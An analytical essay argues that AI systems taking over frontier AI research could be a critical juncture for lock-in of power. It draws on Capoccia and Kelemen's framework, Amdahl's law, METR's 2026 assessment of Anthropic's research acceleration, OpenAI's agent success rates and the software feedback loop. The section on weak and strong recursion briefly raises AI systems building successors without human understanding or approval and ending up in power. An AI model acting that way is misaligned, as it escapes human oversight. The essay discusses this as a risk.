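# Automation of AI research as a critical juncture for lock-in

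## The argument, and what critical junctures and lock-in are

Frontier AI research is the work of designing, training and improving the most capable AI systems. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. Some philosophers, economists and AI researchers expect AI systems to take over most of this work. They claim that whichever company or country leads when that happens may keep its lead, turn it into power over everyone else, and hold its position, or at least its values and institutions, for a very long time. This claim combines two older ideas. The intelligence explosion, from computer science, is a process in which machines that design machines make progress ever faster. A critical juncture, from political science, is a short period in which people's choices shape a long stretch of the history that follows.

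### What goes into AI progress

Developers make a frontier model by running a learning algorithm over an enormous body of data on many thousands of specialised chips. Progress has four main inputs: computing power (compute), algorithms, data and researchers. Compute limits how large a model a developer can train and for how long. Algorithms determine how much ability comes out of each unit of compute. The data consists of text, code, images and, increasingly, practice problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers think of possible improvements, test them in experiments that also use compute, and keep the few that work.

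A better algorithm has much the same effect as more chips, so analysts often combine the two into one quantity called effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives rough growth rates for both. The paper was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI. It estimates that the computation used in leading training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had fallen about threefold a year. Together, these rates imply that effective compute grew about 13.5-fold a year, which the paper rounds down to "over 10x". Improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use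 tools, add perhaps another factor of three, though that number is based on an informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 (2023) took between 100,000 and a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2 (2019). GPT-2 produced grammatical sentences with little meaning, while GPT-4 could answer hard questions about law and science.

Tools such as compilers and faster chips make each AI researcher more productive, but they don't add researchers. People still have to be found and trained, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the growth of research effort worldwide below 5% a year. An AI system that can do a researcher's job avoids that limit, because its developer can run as many copies as its chips allow. On the trends of early 2025, the cost of running a model of given ability fell about tenfold a year and the stock of chips for running models grew about 2.5-fold, which together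 would let the number of copies grow 25-fold a year. The copies can also make AI software more efficient, so that the next generation of copies is cheaper to run or more capable. In this software feedback loop, AI improves AI software, and the better software does the next round of research, without new hardware. If the loop is strong enough, the result is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, accelerating AI progress driven by AI systems improving AI.

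The 25-fold figure covers only labour, which is one of four inputs. Twenty-five times as many researchers sharing the same chips for their experiments will not make progress twenty-five times as fast. One of the main disputes about the argument is how far short of that they would fall.

### The six premises

The argument has six steps, and each assumes the ones before it.

1. AI systems take over most frontier AI research.
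2. AI progress then accelerates.
3. The lead of the first developer to get there grows.
4. Rivals do not catch up in time.
5. The research lead becomes power over others.
6. Whoever holds that power makes it last, or makes the values and institutions behind it last.

"In time" means before the leader has turned its lead into power, so the outcome depends on how fast others catch up and how fast the leader can seize power. For the period to be a critical juncture, choices that people make during it must also decide which actor, which values and which institutions end up in place. If the distribution of chips had settled the matter years earlier, lock-in might still follow, but choices made during the period would not have determined the outcome.

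It is easy to overestimate the probability of a chain like this. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, given the steps before it, should give the whole chain about 26%. But one failed step would not necessarily rule out lock-in. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that several countries, none of them dominant, could each use AI to make their own arrangements permanent at home, or could bind one another with treaties that AI systems enforce. If rivals catch up, the claim about the first developer fails, but those other routes to lock-in remain open.

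MacAskill covers the middle steps of the argument very briefly. He writes that capability in an intelligence explosion would grow so steeply that even a small lead "could soon turn into a decisive advantage". Steep growth does imply that a follower a few months behind has much weaker systems on any given date. But whether the follower can copy the leader's methods, and how much power better systems provide, are separate questions with separate evidence. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his short summary of the essay, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at over one in three, and he is "not very confident" that the events that would fix the future will occur.

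People do not speed up when technology does, which complicates the condition about choices. A fast enough intelligence explosion could make decisions matter more while leaving less time to make them well. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the last hundred years with all the same inventions, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also cite Robert Kennedy's view that if the decision in the Cuban missile crisis had been forced within twenty-four hours, it would probably have been different and riskier.

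### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked as a statistician on Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team, gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This inference has a gap, because each improvement could make the next one either easier or harder to find. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to come from a better theory of the brain. His reasoning concerned a contest between machines and people and did not involve rival laboratories.

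In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI project could outpace the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that once a project's AI could improve itself effectively, the project could leave everyone else behind in a very short time. Hanson expected AI to advance through many small improvements spread over many teams, who would trade with and copy one another, so that the whole economy would speed up. He cited farming and industry, where the gains had spread well beyond the first adopters. Neither persuaded the other. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recast the question in economic terms, asking how much growth results when a mind reinvests its output in improving itself. He subtitled the closing chapter "An Open Problem".

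Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) extended this reasoning to power. It asked when a leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough for one actor to dominate all others if it chooses. Bostrom's answer depended mostly on how quickly AI went from roughly human to far superhuman ability. Two projects would be unlikely to be making that transition at the same time if it took days, but several probably would be if it took decades. More recent writers have largely replaced the lone self-improving machine with a company or state that runs very large numbers of AI researchers. This version is easier to compare with evidence because companies already report on how they use AI in their own research.

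### What makes a juncture critical

Many political scientists think of institutions as stable for long periods, separated by short periods of upheaval called critical junctures. For years they applied the term to almost any dramatic change. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defined it more narrowly, as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. The period must be short relative to its effects, so a decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later but not for one the following year. The outcome must also be specific, because a crisis that transforms a country's party system may leave its form of government unchanged. "A critical juncture for humanity" is too vague to test, but a critical juncture for the distribution of power among states, or for one state's constitution, is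 specific enough.

Capoccia and Kelemen measure how critical a juncture was in two ways. The probability jump is the rise in the outcome's probability from its lowest point just before or during the juncture, with extra credit for ending near certainty. Temporal leverage compares the length of the effect with the length of the juncture. They combine the two in a formula:

criticalness = [(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁)] × ln(T₁ / T₀)

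P₀ is that lowest probability and P₁ the probability once the juncture is over; T₀ is the length of the juncture and T₁ the time from its end to the outcome. They mean the formula as an aid to thought and do not propose that historians compute scores. In their illustration, decisions that raise an outcome's probability from 10% to 60% years in advance can count for more than decisions that raise it from 90% to 95% a few hours beforehand. The probability part alone is 0.33 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

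The logarithm deserves some attention from anyone who wants to apply this to lock-in. Two years of choices with effects for a thousand years give ln 500, about 6.2. One month with effects for twelve years gives ln 144, about 5.0. So an enormous duration adds little to the score, and whoever calls the automation of AI research a critical juncture has to show mainly that choices made then would move the odds. (The score concerns how decisive a period was. How much was at stake is a different matter, and there a thousand years would count for a great deal more than twelve.)

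A critical juncture can also end without change. Capoccia and Kelemen count a period as critical if powerful people seriously considered a new arrangement and could have adopted it, even if they then restored the old one. They warn that scholars who study only upheavals have a biased sample. If AI research were automated and the balance of power stayed the same, the period might still have been critical in this sense.

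Some sudden changes are not critical junctures. When a cause builds up steadily until it passes a threshold, the result is a tipping point, and no brief period gave anyone special influence over it. Leadership in AI could be a tipping point if it simply follows from many years of investment in chips. Other events don't qualify because somebody would soon have made the same choice anyway. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1963 and 1964 that European law creates rights which people can use in national courts, and that it overrides national law. These rulings were cornerstones of the European Union's legal order, but Capoccia and Kelemen doubt that they amount to a critical juncture, because the court had a lasting motive to rule this way and a steady flow of cases, and might well have made the same rulings later. They see a much stronger candidate in an obscure treaty article that lets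 national judges refer questions to the court. A low-level German customs official had suggested it, and the governments might easily have left it out. A breakthrough that three AI companies are all about to make looks more like the rulings, since another company would soon make it if the first did not.

*What is a Critical Juncture?* (Soifer, 2009) divides the causes of a juncture into two kinds. Permissive conditions loosen the usual constraints so that choice or chance can make a difference, and productive conditions then determine the particular result. In Soifer's 2012 version, as summarised in *The Critical Juncture Concept's Evolving Capacity to Explain Policy Change* (Hogan, 2019), the juncture lasts as long as the permissive conditions do. Hogan adds that most crises lead to continuity or small adjustments. In his account, after a crisis discredits the old policy, reformers still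 have to agree on a replacement, and if they fail, the old policy tends to survive. Fast AI progress might likewise loosen many constraints without anyone establishing new policies or institutions.

### A worked case: Germany in January 1933

Capoccia and Kelemen take this example from the historian Henry Ashby Turner, who reconstructed the thirty days before Hitler became chancellor. The unit of analysis is the German political regime, and the outcome is a consolidated Nazi dictatorship. In Soifer's terms, the permissive condition was the social and political crisis, and the productive conditions were the decisions of about a dozen men and some luck. Turner thought that by January a return to full democracy was no longer possible, but a military regime still was. He worked largely from documents that earlier historians didn't have, and concluded that these men were free to decide as they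 liked.

Would a different decision have made a difference? Turner thought so. The army had the strength to keep order and push the Nazis to the margins, much of it was hostile to Hitler, and the party was losing votes. On that view the probability of a Nazi dictatorship was dramatically higher on 30 January, when Hitler took office, than it had been a month before. Temporal leverage was high as well, at one month against the twelve years of the regime. (Strictly, the formula uses the time until an outcome, and here its inventors use the life of the regime instead. For questions about lock-in that looser reading is the more useful one.)

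The weak point is the counterfactual, because nobody can rerun January 1933. A historian who believes that conservative interests would have installed Hitler by the summer anyway will see a far smaller jump. Capoccia and Kelemen accept that if powerful interests had steered the dozen men, there would have been very little "critical" about that month. Claims about AI are even harder to test, since there are no documents yet.

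The regime met every test for a critical juncture, but it lasted only twelve years before foreign armies destroyed it in 1945.

### Lock-in and path dependence

Path dependence means that earlier steps shape what is possible or likely later, usually because they become harder to reverse. Its strength varies, and it is often temporary. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which some feature of the world, such as who rules or by what values, is very unlikely to change for a very long time. Nazi rule in Germany was path-dependent for twelve years but never came close to lock-in.

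MacAskill finds "lock-in" an awkward word because it is hard to define. If it means a state that nobody can leave, it excludes a ruler who could change course on any day but never does, which is one of the cases people worry about most. If it means any state that will probably persist, much depends on what counts as persisting, because a society caught in an endless cycle of boom and bust is always changing but still stuck. The best definition he knows comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can do). They propose that a feature is locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before that time about how it would turn out in the long run, and far less afterwards.

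On this definition, lock-in is a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp line between the two. MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which requires that history could easily have gone another way, that the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole future, and that it changes how good or bad we should expect that future to be. Nothing in particular has to stay constant. For example, if either the United States or China became dominant after the arrival of superintelligent AI, its system of government might change many times, but which country had won could still matter in the very long run.

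One drawback of defining lock-in by uncertainty is that uncertainty can fall either because someone made a choice or because observers learned where events were already heading. Only the first case involves a critical juncture. If every path led to the same outcome, that outcome would be permanent even though no decision made in the period caused it.

An obvious objection to the lock-in argument is that nothing in politics has ever been permanent. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but then settles into a slot. This analogy shows only that past turmoil is compatible with later stability. His argument therefore depends on his claim that advanced technology could remove the usual causes of change, such as the deaths of rulers and interference from abroad.

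MacAskill also makes an argument about timing that doesn't require exotic technology at the outset. Rulers who are secure for ten years could spend them building the means to stay for another twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. Suppose, for illustration, that rulers face a 10% risk of losing power in each period, and that the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the last. They would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, which add up to more than ten thousand years. If every period lasted ten years, they would have the same chance of surviving only a century. The argument depends on the periods continuing to lengthen, which MacAskill presents as a possibility, without evidence that any regime has managed it for long. If it can happen, the point of no return may come well before anyone has the tools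 for permanent control.

### The actor, its values and its institutions

An actor, its values or its institutions might last, and one can last without the others. The actor is whoever holds the power, which could be a person, a company, a state or conceivably an AI system. Its values are what it aims at, and its institutions are the rules and offices through which it acts. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule for traffic in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to the Netherlands, Germany, Poland and much of the rest of Europe. Most of the continent still drives on the right, long after Napoleon lost power. MacAskill thinks some of the liberal values held by the drafters of the American constitution have survived in recognisable form for about two and a half centuries. He suggests that if the United States leads in superintelligent AI and builds those values into institutions that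 AI systems enforce, the drafters may turn out to have shaped the very long-term future.

Conversely, a dictator with an unlimited lifespan might rethink his values or give up power, so his programme could end while he was still alive. Or a government might take over the leading AI company, replacing the actor but keeping the models and whatever values their training gave them.

MacAskill cares most about values and much less about whether a particular person or regime survives. Many people would reasonably disagree, because never being able to remove a ruler is a serious loss even if he has decent values and governs well. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still give very different odds of "lock-in", because one is thinking about who rules and the other about what the rulers want.

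## When AI does most AI research: the threshold and how near it is

AI research is a cycle in which researchers choose a direction, design an approach, write code and assemble data, run experiments, analyse the results and report them to colleagues. AI systems became good at some of these tasks well before others. "AI does most AI research" can therefore mean several things, and a company may meet one definition long before another.

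### What counts as "most"

The simplest measure is the share of research tasks that AI systems finish without help. A company can calculate this from its own records. But the result depends on which tasks its staff choose to hand over. It also counts an hour of watching a training run as much as an hour of deciding what to train.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models.

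Forethought's researchers use a much stricter standard, which they call ASARA ("AI systems for AI R&D automation"): systems that can carry out the whole research cycle without human researchers. A company whose AI did 95% of the work would not have ASARA if the remaining 5% needed people.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it either by a superhuman AI research scientist or by a new generation of models taking a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.

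Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The company has judged itself against a doubling of its research pace. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic could cross this threshold without any AI system working alone. But because the progress must be "attributable to AI", the company has to estimate how fast it would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe.

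### Why "most" is so far from "all"

Suppose that improving a model takes 100 hours of work, and that AI can do 80 of those hours 12 times faster. The 80 hours shrink to 6.7, people still need 20 hours for the rest, and the total comes to 26.7. The whole job goes 3.75 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 hours would remain, so the job could never go more than five times faster. In general, if AI does a share p of the work and does it s times faster, then

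overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of work AI does | Overall speed-up if AI is 12 times faster | Upper limit if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.75 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 10.8 | 100 |
| 100% | 12 | none |

Automating the last few per cent of the work speeds up research far more than automating the first fifty. If AI is 12 times faster, Anthropic's threshold of a doubling requires it to do about 55% of the work, while the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level requires about 87%. Anthropic's threshold is therefore much closer to the ordinary meaning of "most".

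The sum treats research as a fixed list of jobs, which it isn't. When code takes little time to write, a researcher can run ten experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run, and some of the 20 human hours disappear. But experiments still have to wait for chips, however quickly they are written. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI warned that tasks that are hard to automate could hold back progress as they fill more of its researchers' time, and that compute could become a tighter limit as other obstacles shrink.

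It is also hard to infer the speed of a company's research from its output. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, argued that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He calculated that standard economic models still imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

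That assumption matters a lot. Suppose coding once took half of a researcher's time, and every result needed a fixed amount of code. If coding then took no time, researchers could at most double their results and their code. An eightfold rise in code suggests that people now use much more code for each result. Some of the extra code may come from useful experiments that they would once have skipped, and some may be longer or less necessary.

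### Weak and strong recursion

In November 2026, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who now works at OpenAI, distinguished two kinds of self-improvement in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Ironworkers used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball considers weak recursion the normal pattern in the history of technology and thinks strong recursion has never happened. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at the AI companies, growing quickly, and almost no evidence of strong recursion.

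This distinction matters a great deal for human control because, if AI systems planned and built their own successors, people might not understand or approve what came next. Ball thinks letting that happen would be a bad idea.

The difference between weak and strong recursion matters less for speed. In the 80% example, recursion is weak because people still do a fifth of the original work, yet the research goes almost four times faster. Ball expects that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year or so than anyone has seen so far. The lock-in argument only requires a company to pull ahead of its rivals and stay there, which it could do while its own staff chose every research direction. Strong recursion would remove the limit that human working hours put on the pace, and it would make it possible for AI systems themselves to end up in power. Its absence so far is therefore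 more reassuring about the risk of losing control to AI systems than about the risk of one company or state leaving the others behind.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until autumn 2026, most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research was weak. Companies relied heavily on asking their staff, and METR (2026) warned in February that software developers' estimates of their own gains "can be quite unreliable". Experiments had also become harder to run. METR had recruited 57 developers for a second study of AI's effect on productivity, but the developers and tasks that gained the most from AI could drop out of the sample, so the true gains might be much larger than measured.

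In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report (2026) and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. According to METR, the staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence. METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of research accelerating substantially before AI automated all of it.

Anthropic then gave METR much more information. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, code counts, and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff, but did not try out the unreleased models themselves.

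The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine the results of many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgment, which was not unanimous, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

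The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A reader with only the benchmark scores could reasonably think that little had changed. METR's greater confidence rests partly on evidence that Anthropic didn't allow it to publish.

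Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. With these models in the data, a lasting change in the trend looks more plausible than a single jump.

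#### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, so compute growth could not explain the change. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% by its subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves on the figure, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

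The interviews suggest how AI might have had this effect. One researcher, whom Brinsa cites, told METR that testing an idea used to take a day or two of programming, so some experiments never happened. With AI's help, staff tested far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the answers were right, they would be compatible with a doubling for the company as a whole, because faster individuals still have to wait for training runs and many of their extra experiments will lead nowhere.

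The 80% estimate also bears on whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7, which is short of a doubling. But AI was already helping researchers before October 2025, so the comparison with that period understates how much faster they work than they would without AI. The first correction lowers the estimate of AI's effect and the second raises it, and nobody has published the numbers needed to determine whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

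People who have looked closely give slightly different answers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The private version of Anthropic's report had already conceded this. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below a factor of two, and it said that exceeding that factor overall seemed plausible. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

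A few days before METR published, Anthropic made a more formal disclosure in an amendment to its S-1, the document in which an American company describes its business and risks to investors before selling shares to the public. In the passage Ball quotes, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. The warning shows that Anthropic no longer treated the threshold as remote, but not that it had met the definition, since companies have legal reasons to mention risks generously in an S-1.

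Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to METR in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, he said, but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against its scaling policy.

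#### Reasons for doubt

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR has some independence because it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies give it access to their models.

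METR also listed reasons its estimate could be too high. The index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to check. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to a normal pace look like an acceleration. METR could also have underestimated the change, since some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes understated gains in real-world usefulness.

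Ball mentions sceptics, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. Sceptics complained that the redacted report lacked empirical rigour, or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of the objection about compute. As Ball notes, companies also use enormous amounts of compute to run models that write code, design experiments and produce training data, and they had expanded this use greatly since METR's baseline period. So some of the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI is due to the chips the AI runs on. The acceleration is still real, but a company would need the chips as well as the model to repeat it.

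A change of method could also speed up progress without any automation. Epoch AI found that AI capability had accelerated since 2023 on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. A new training technique can evidently produce a speed-up as large as the one METR measured. Reasoning models are a weaker explanation for Anthropic's later rise, though, because they first appeared in 2024 and METR's baseline period already includes much of their progress.

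The evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely and a contribution from AI very likely. The figure of two is much less certain.

### What OpenAI's agents can and cannot do

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's coding agents completed tasks without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

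Agents that fail at about two thirds of the tasks that would fill an afternoon or a working day can't often finish several days' work alone. The announced intern, however, works "under human direction", which explains most of the apparent conflict, since an agent that needs a correction every few hours can still complete a long project. The same system can therefore be much closer to a threshold based on how much it helps researchers than to one based on how independently it works.

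The success rate also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar, in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, gives success rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI warned that researchers might have changed which tasks they gave to the agents, so some of the improvement since March may not be real.

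Researchers at OpenAI value these tools. By October the median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at the company's list prices, and the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team of 60 with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive with agents. This estimate relies on a hypothetical question put to people who like the tools, but it is far smaller than the twelvefold gains in Anthropic's polls.

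Another survey question resembled OpenAI's definition of the High level. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (Infobae, 2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. The sample is small, and the question measured preference rather than output. Still, the answers suggest that OpenAI's latest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, are at or above the High level for self-improvement. The Critical level looks much further away.

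The main reason is that people still supply most of the ideas. Researchers told OpenAI that humans had come up with all the central ideas they could name behind GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited every idea to people. Several researchers complained that agents lacked "research taste", the sense of which questions are worth pursuing, although one had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

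OpenAI's figures for the output of this work are less dramatic than Anthropic's. Its internal capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since late 2024. The two indices use different benchmarks, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is far from a doubling. Either Anthropic has gained more from automation than OpenAI, or at least one company's measurement is misleading.

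### Open-ended research

OpenAI's success rates are for tasks that somebody has already defined, and METR's finding about Anthropic is likewise limited to well-specified tasks. Ball suspects that the people specifying such tasks are very often human researchers, who work towards goals that managers and executives have set. OpenAI's records fit that suspicion. According to Help Net Security, the company's researchers increased their use of agents at every stage of research between January and August 2026, but rarely used them for high-level planning.

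Brinsa points out that a researcher with a clear experimental result still has to choose the next experiment, which can be the harder part. That choice has no answer key, so a benchmark index would barely reflect a weakness in it. According to TechRadar, OpenAI reports that its agents still struggle with research judgment and with planning experiments, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to fix.

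Planning and judgment would fill much of the remaining 20 hours in the example above. The time between AI doing most AI research and doing all of it will depend largely on how long these take to automate.

### A point or a stretch of time

Different definitions put the threshold at different dates. Anthropic may have met its own test of a doubling between July and October 2026. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of work that Claude leads and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Todd's and OpenAI's dates could easily be too early. Todd extrapolates from only a few months of data, and if the hardest work comes last, Claude's share should grow more slowly as it approaches 100%. OpenAI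 may also miss its target.

Even on these optimistic dates, crossing the threshold would take at least a year and a half. It could take much longer if judgment about research proves hard to automate.

A period of that length can still be a critical juncture, because Capoccia and Kelemen require only that it be short relative to its effects. If the effects lasted a century, a six-month juncture would have a temporal leverage of ln 200 (about 5.3) by their formula, and a three-year one would have ln 33 (about 3.5). Three years is still brief by historical standards, and it gives people more time to deliberate than six months would.

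There may be no single leader "at that point", because different companies could pass different thresholds first. Anthropic might be the first to double its speed, OpenAI the first whose agents finish most day-long tasks, and a third company the first to automate everything. If the arithmetic of the last few per cent is right, the first company to automate everything may gain far more speed than the first to pass the halfway mark. An early lead in automation would then matter less than the argument assumes, unless it also helped the company reach full automation first.

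A gradual rise in AI's share of research also looks more like a tipping point than a critical juncture, because no single decision could easily have gone differently. The stages at which people deliberately hand over more authority, for instance by letting agents choose research directions, are more likely to involve real choices.

Outsiders may not know when those choices arise. In November, METR judged that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, and it could do so only because Anthropic had opened its records. For almost four months, nearly everyone in a position to act on that possibility was inside Anthropic.

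## Whether automated research makes AI progress accelerate

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A company could speed up once like this and then continue at the new speed for years. But an intelligence explosion requires each improvement to AI to bring the next one sooner.

### The software feedback loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain how automated research could make AI progress accelerate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their toy model, AI can do all of a developer's research, and the developer has a fixed stock of chips that can at first run only one AI researcher. This researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

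The easiest ideas are now gone, so the next doubling takes more papers. Suppose the number triples each time. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and then four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the number of papers rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. If this continued without end, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, but only because the toy model sets no limit on it.

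The workforce doubles whenever efficiency does, so progress speeds up if the work needed for each doubling less than doubles. The returns to research, r, capture this in one number: how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. For a given r, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers do that work, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

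2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, and at r = 0.8, about 19% more. At r = 3, if the first doubling took a month, the next three would take 19 days, 12 days and just under 8 days.

### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r before full automation by using data on human research. Epoch AI studied image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. It compared this with the growth in the number of researchers in the field and got a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also report Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software, which run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

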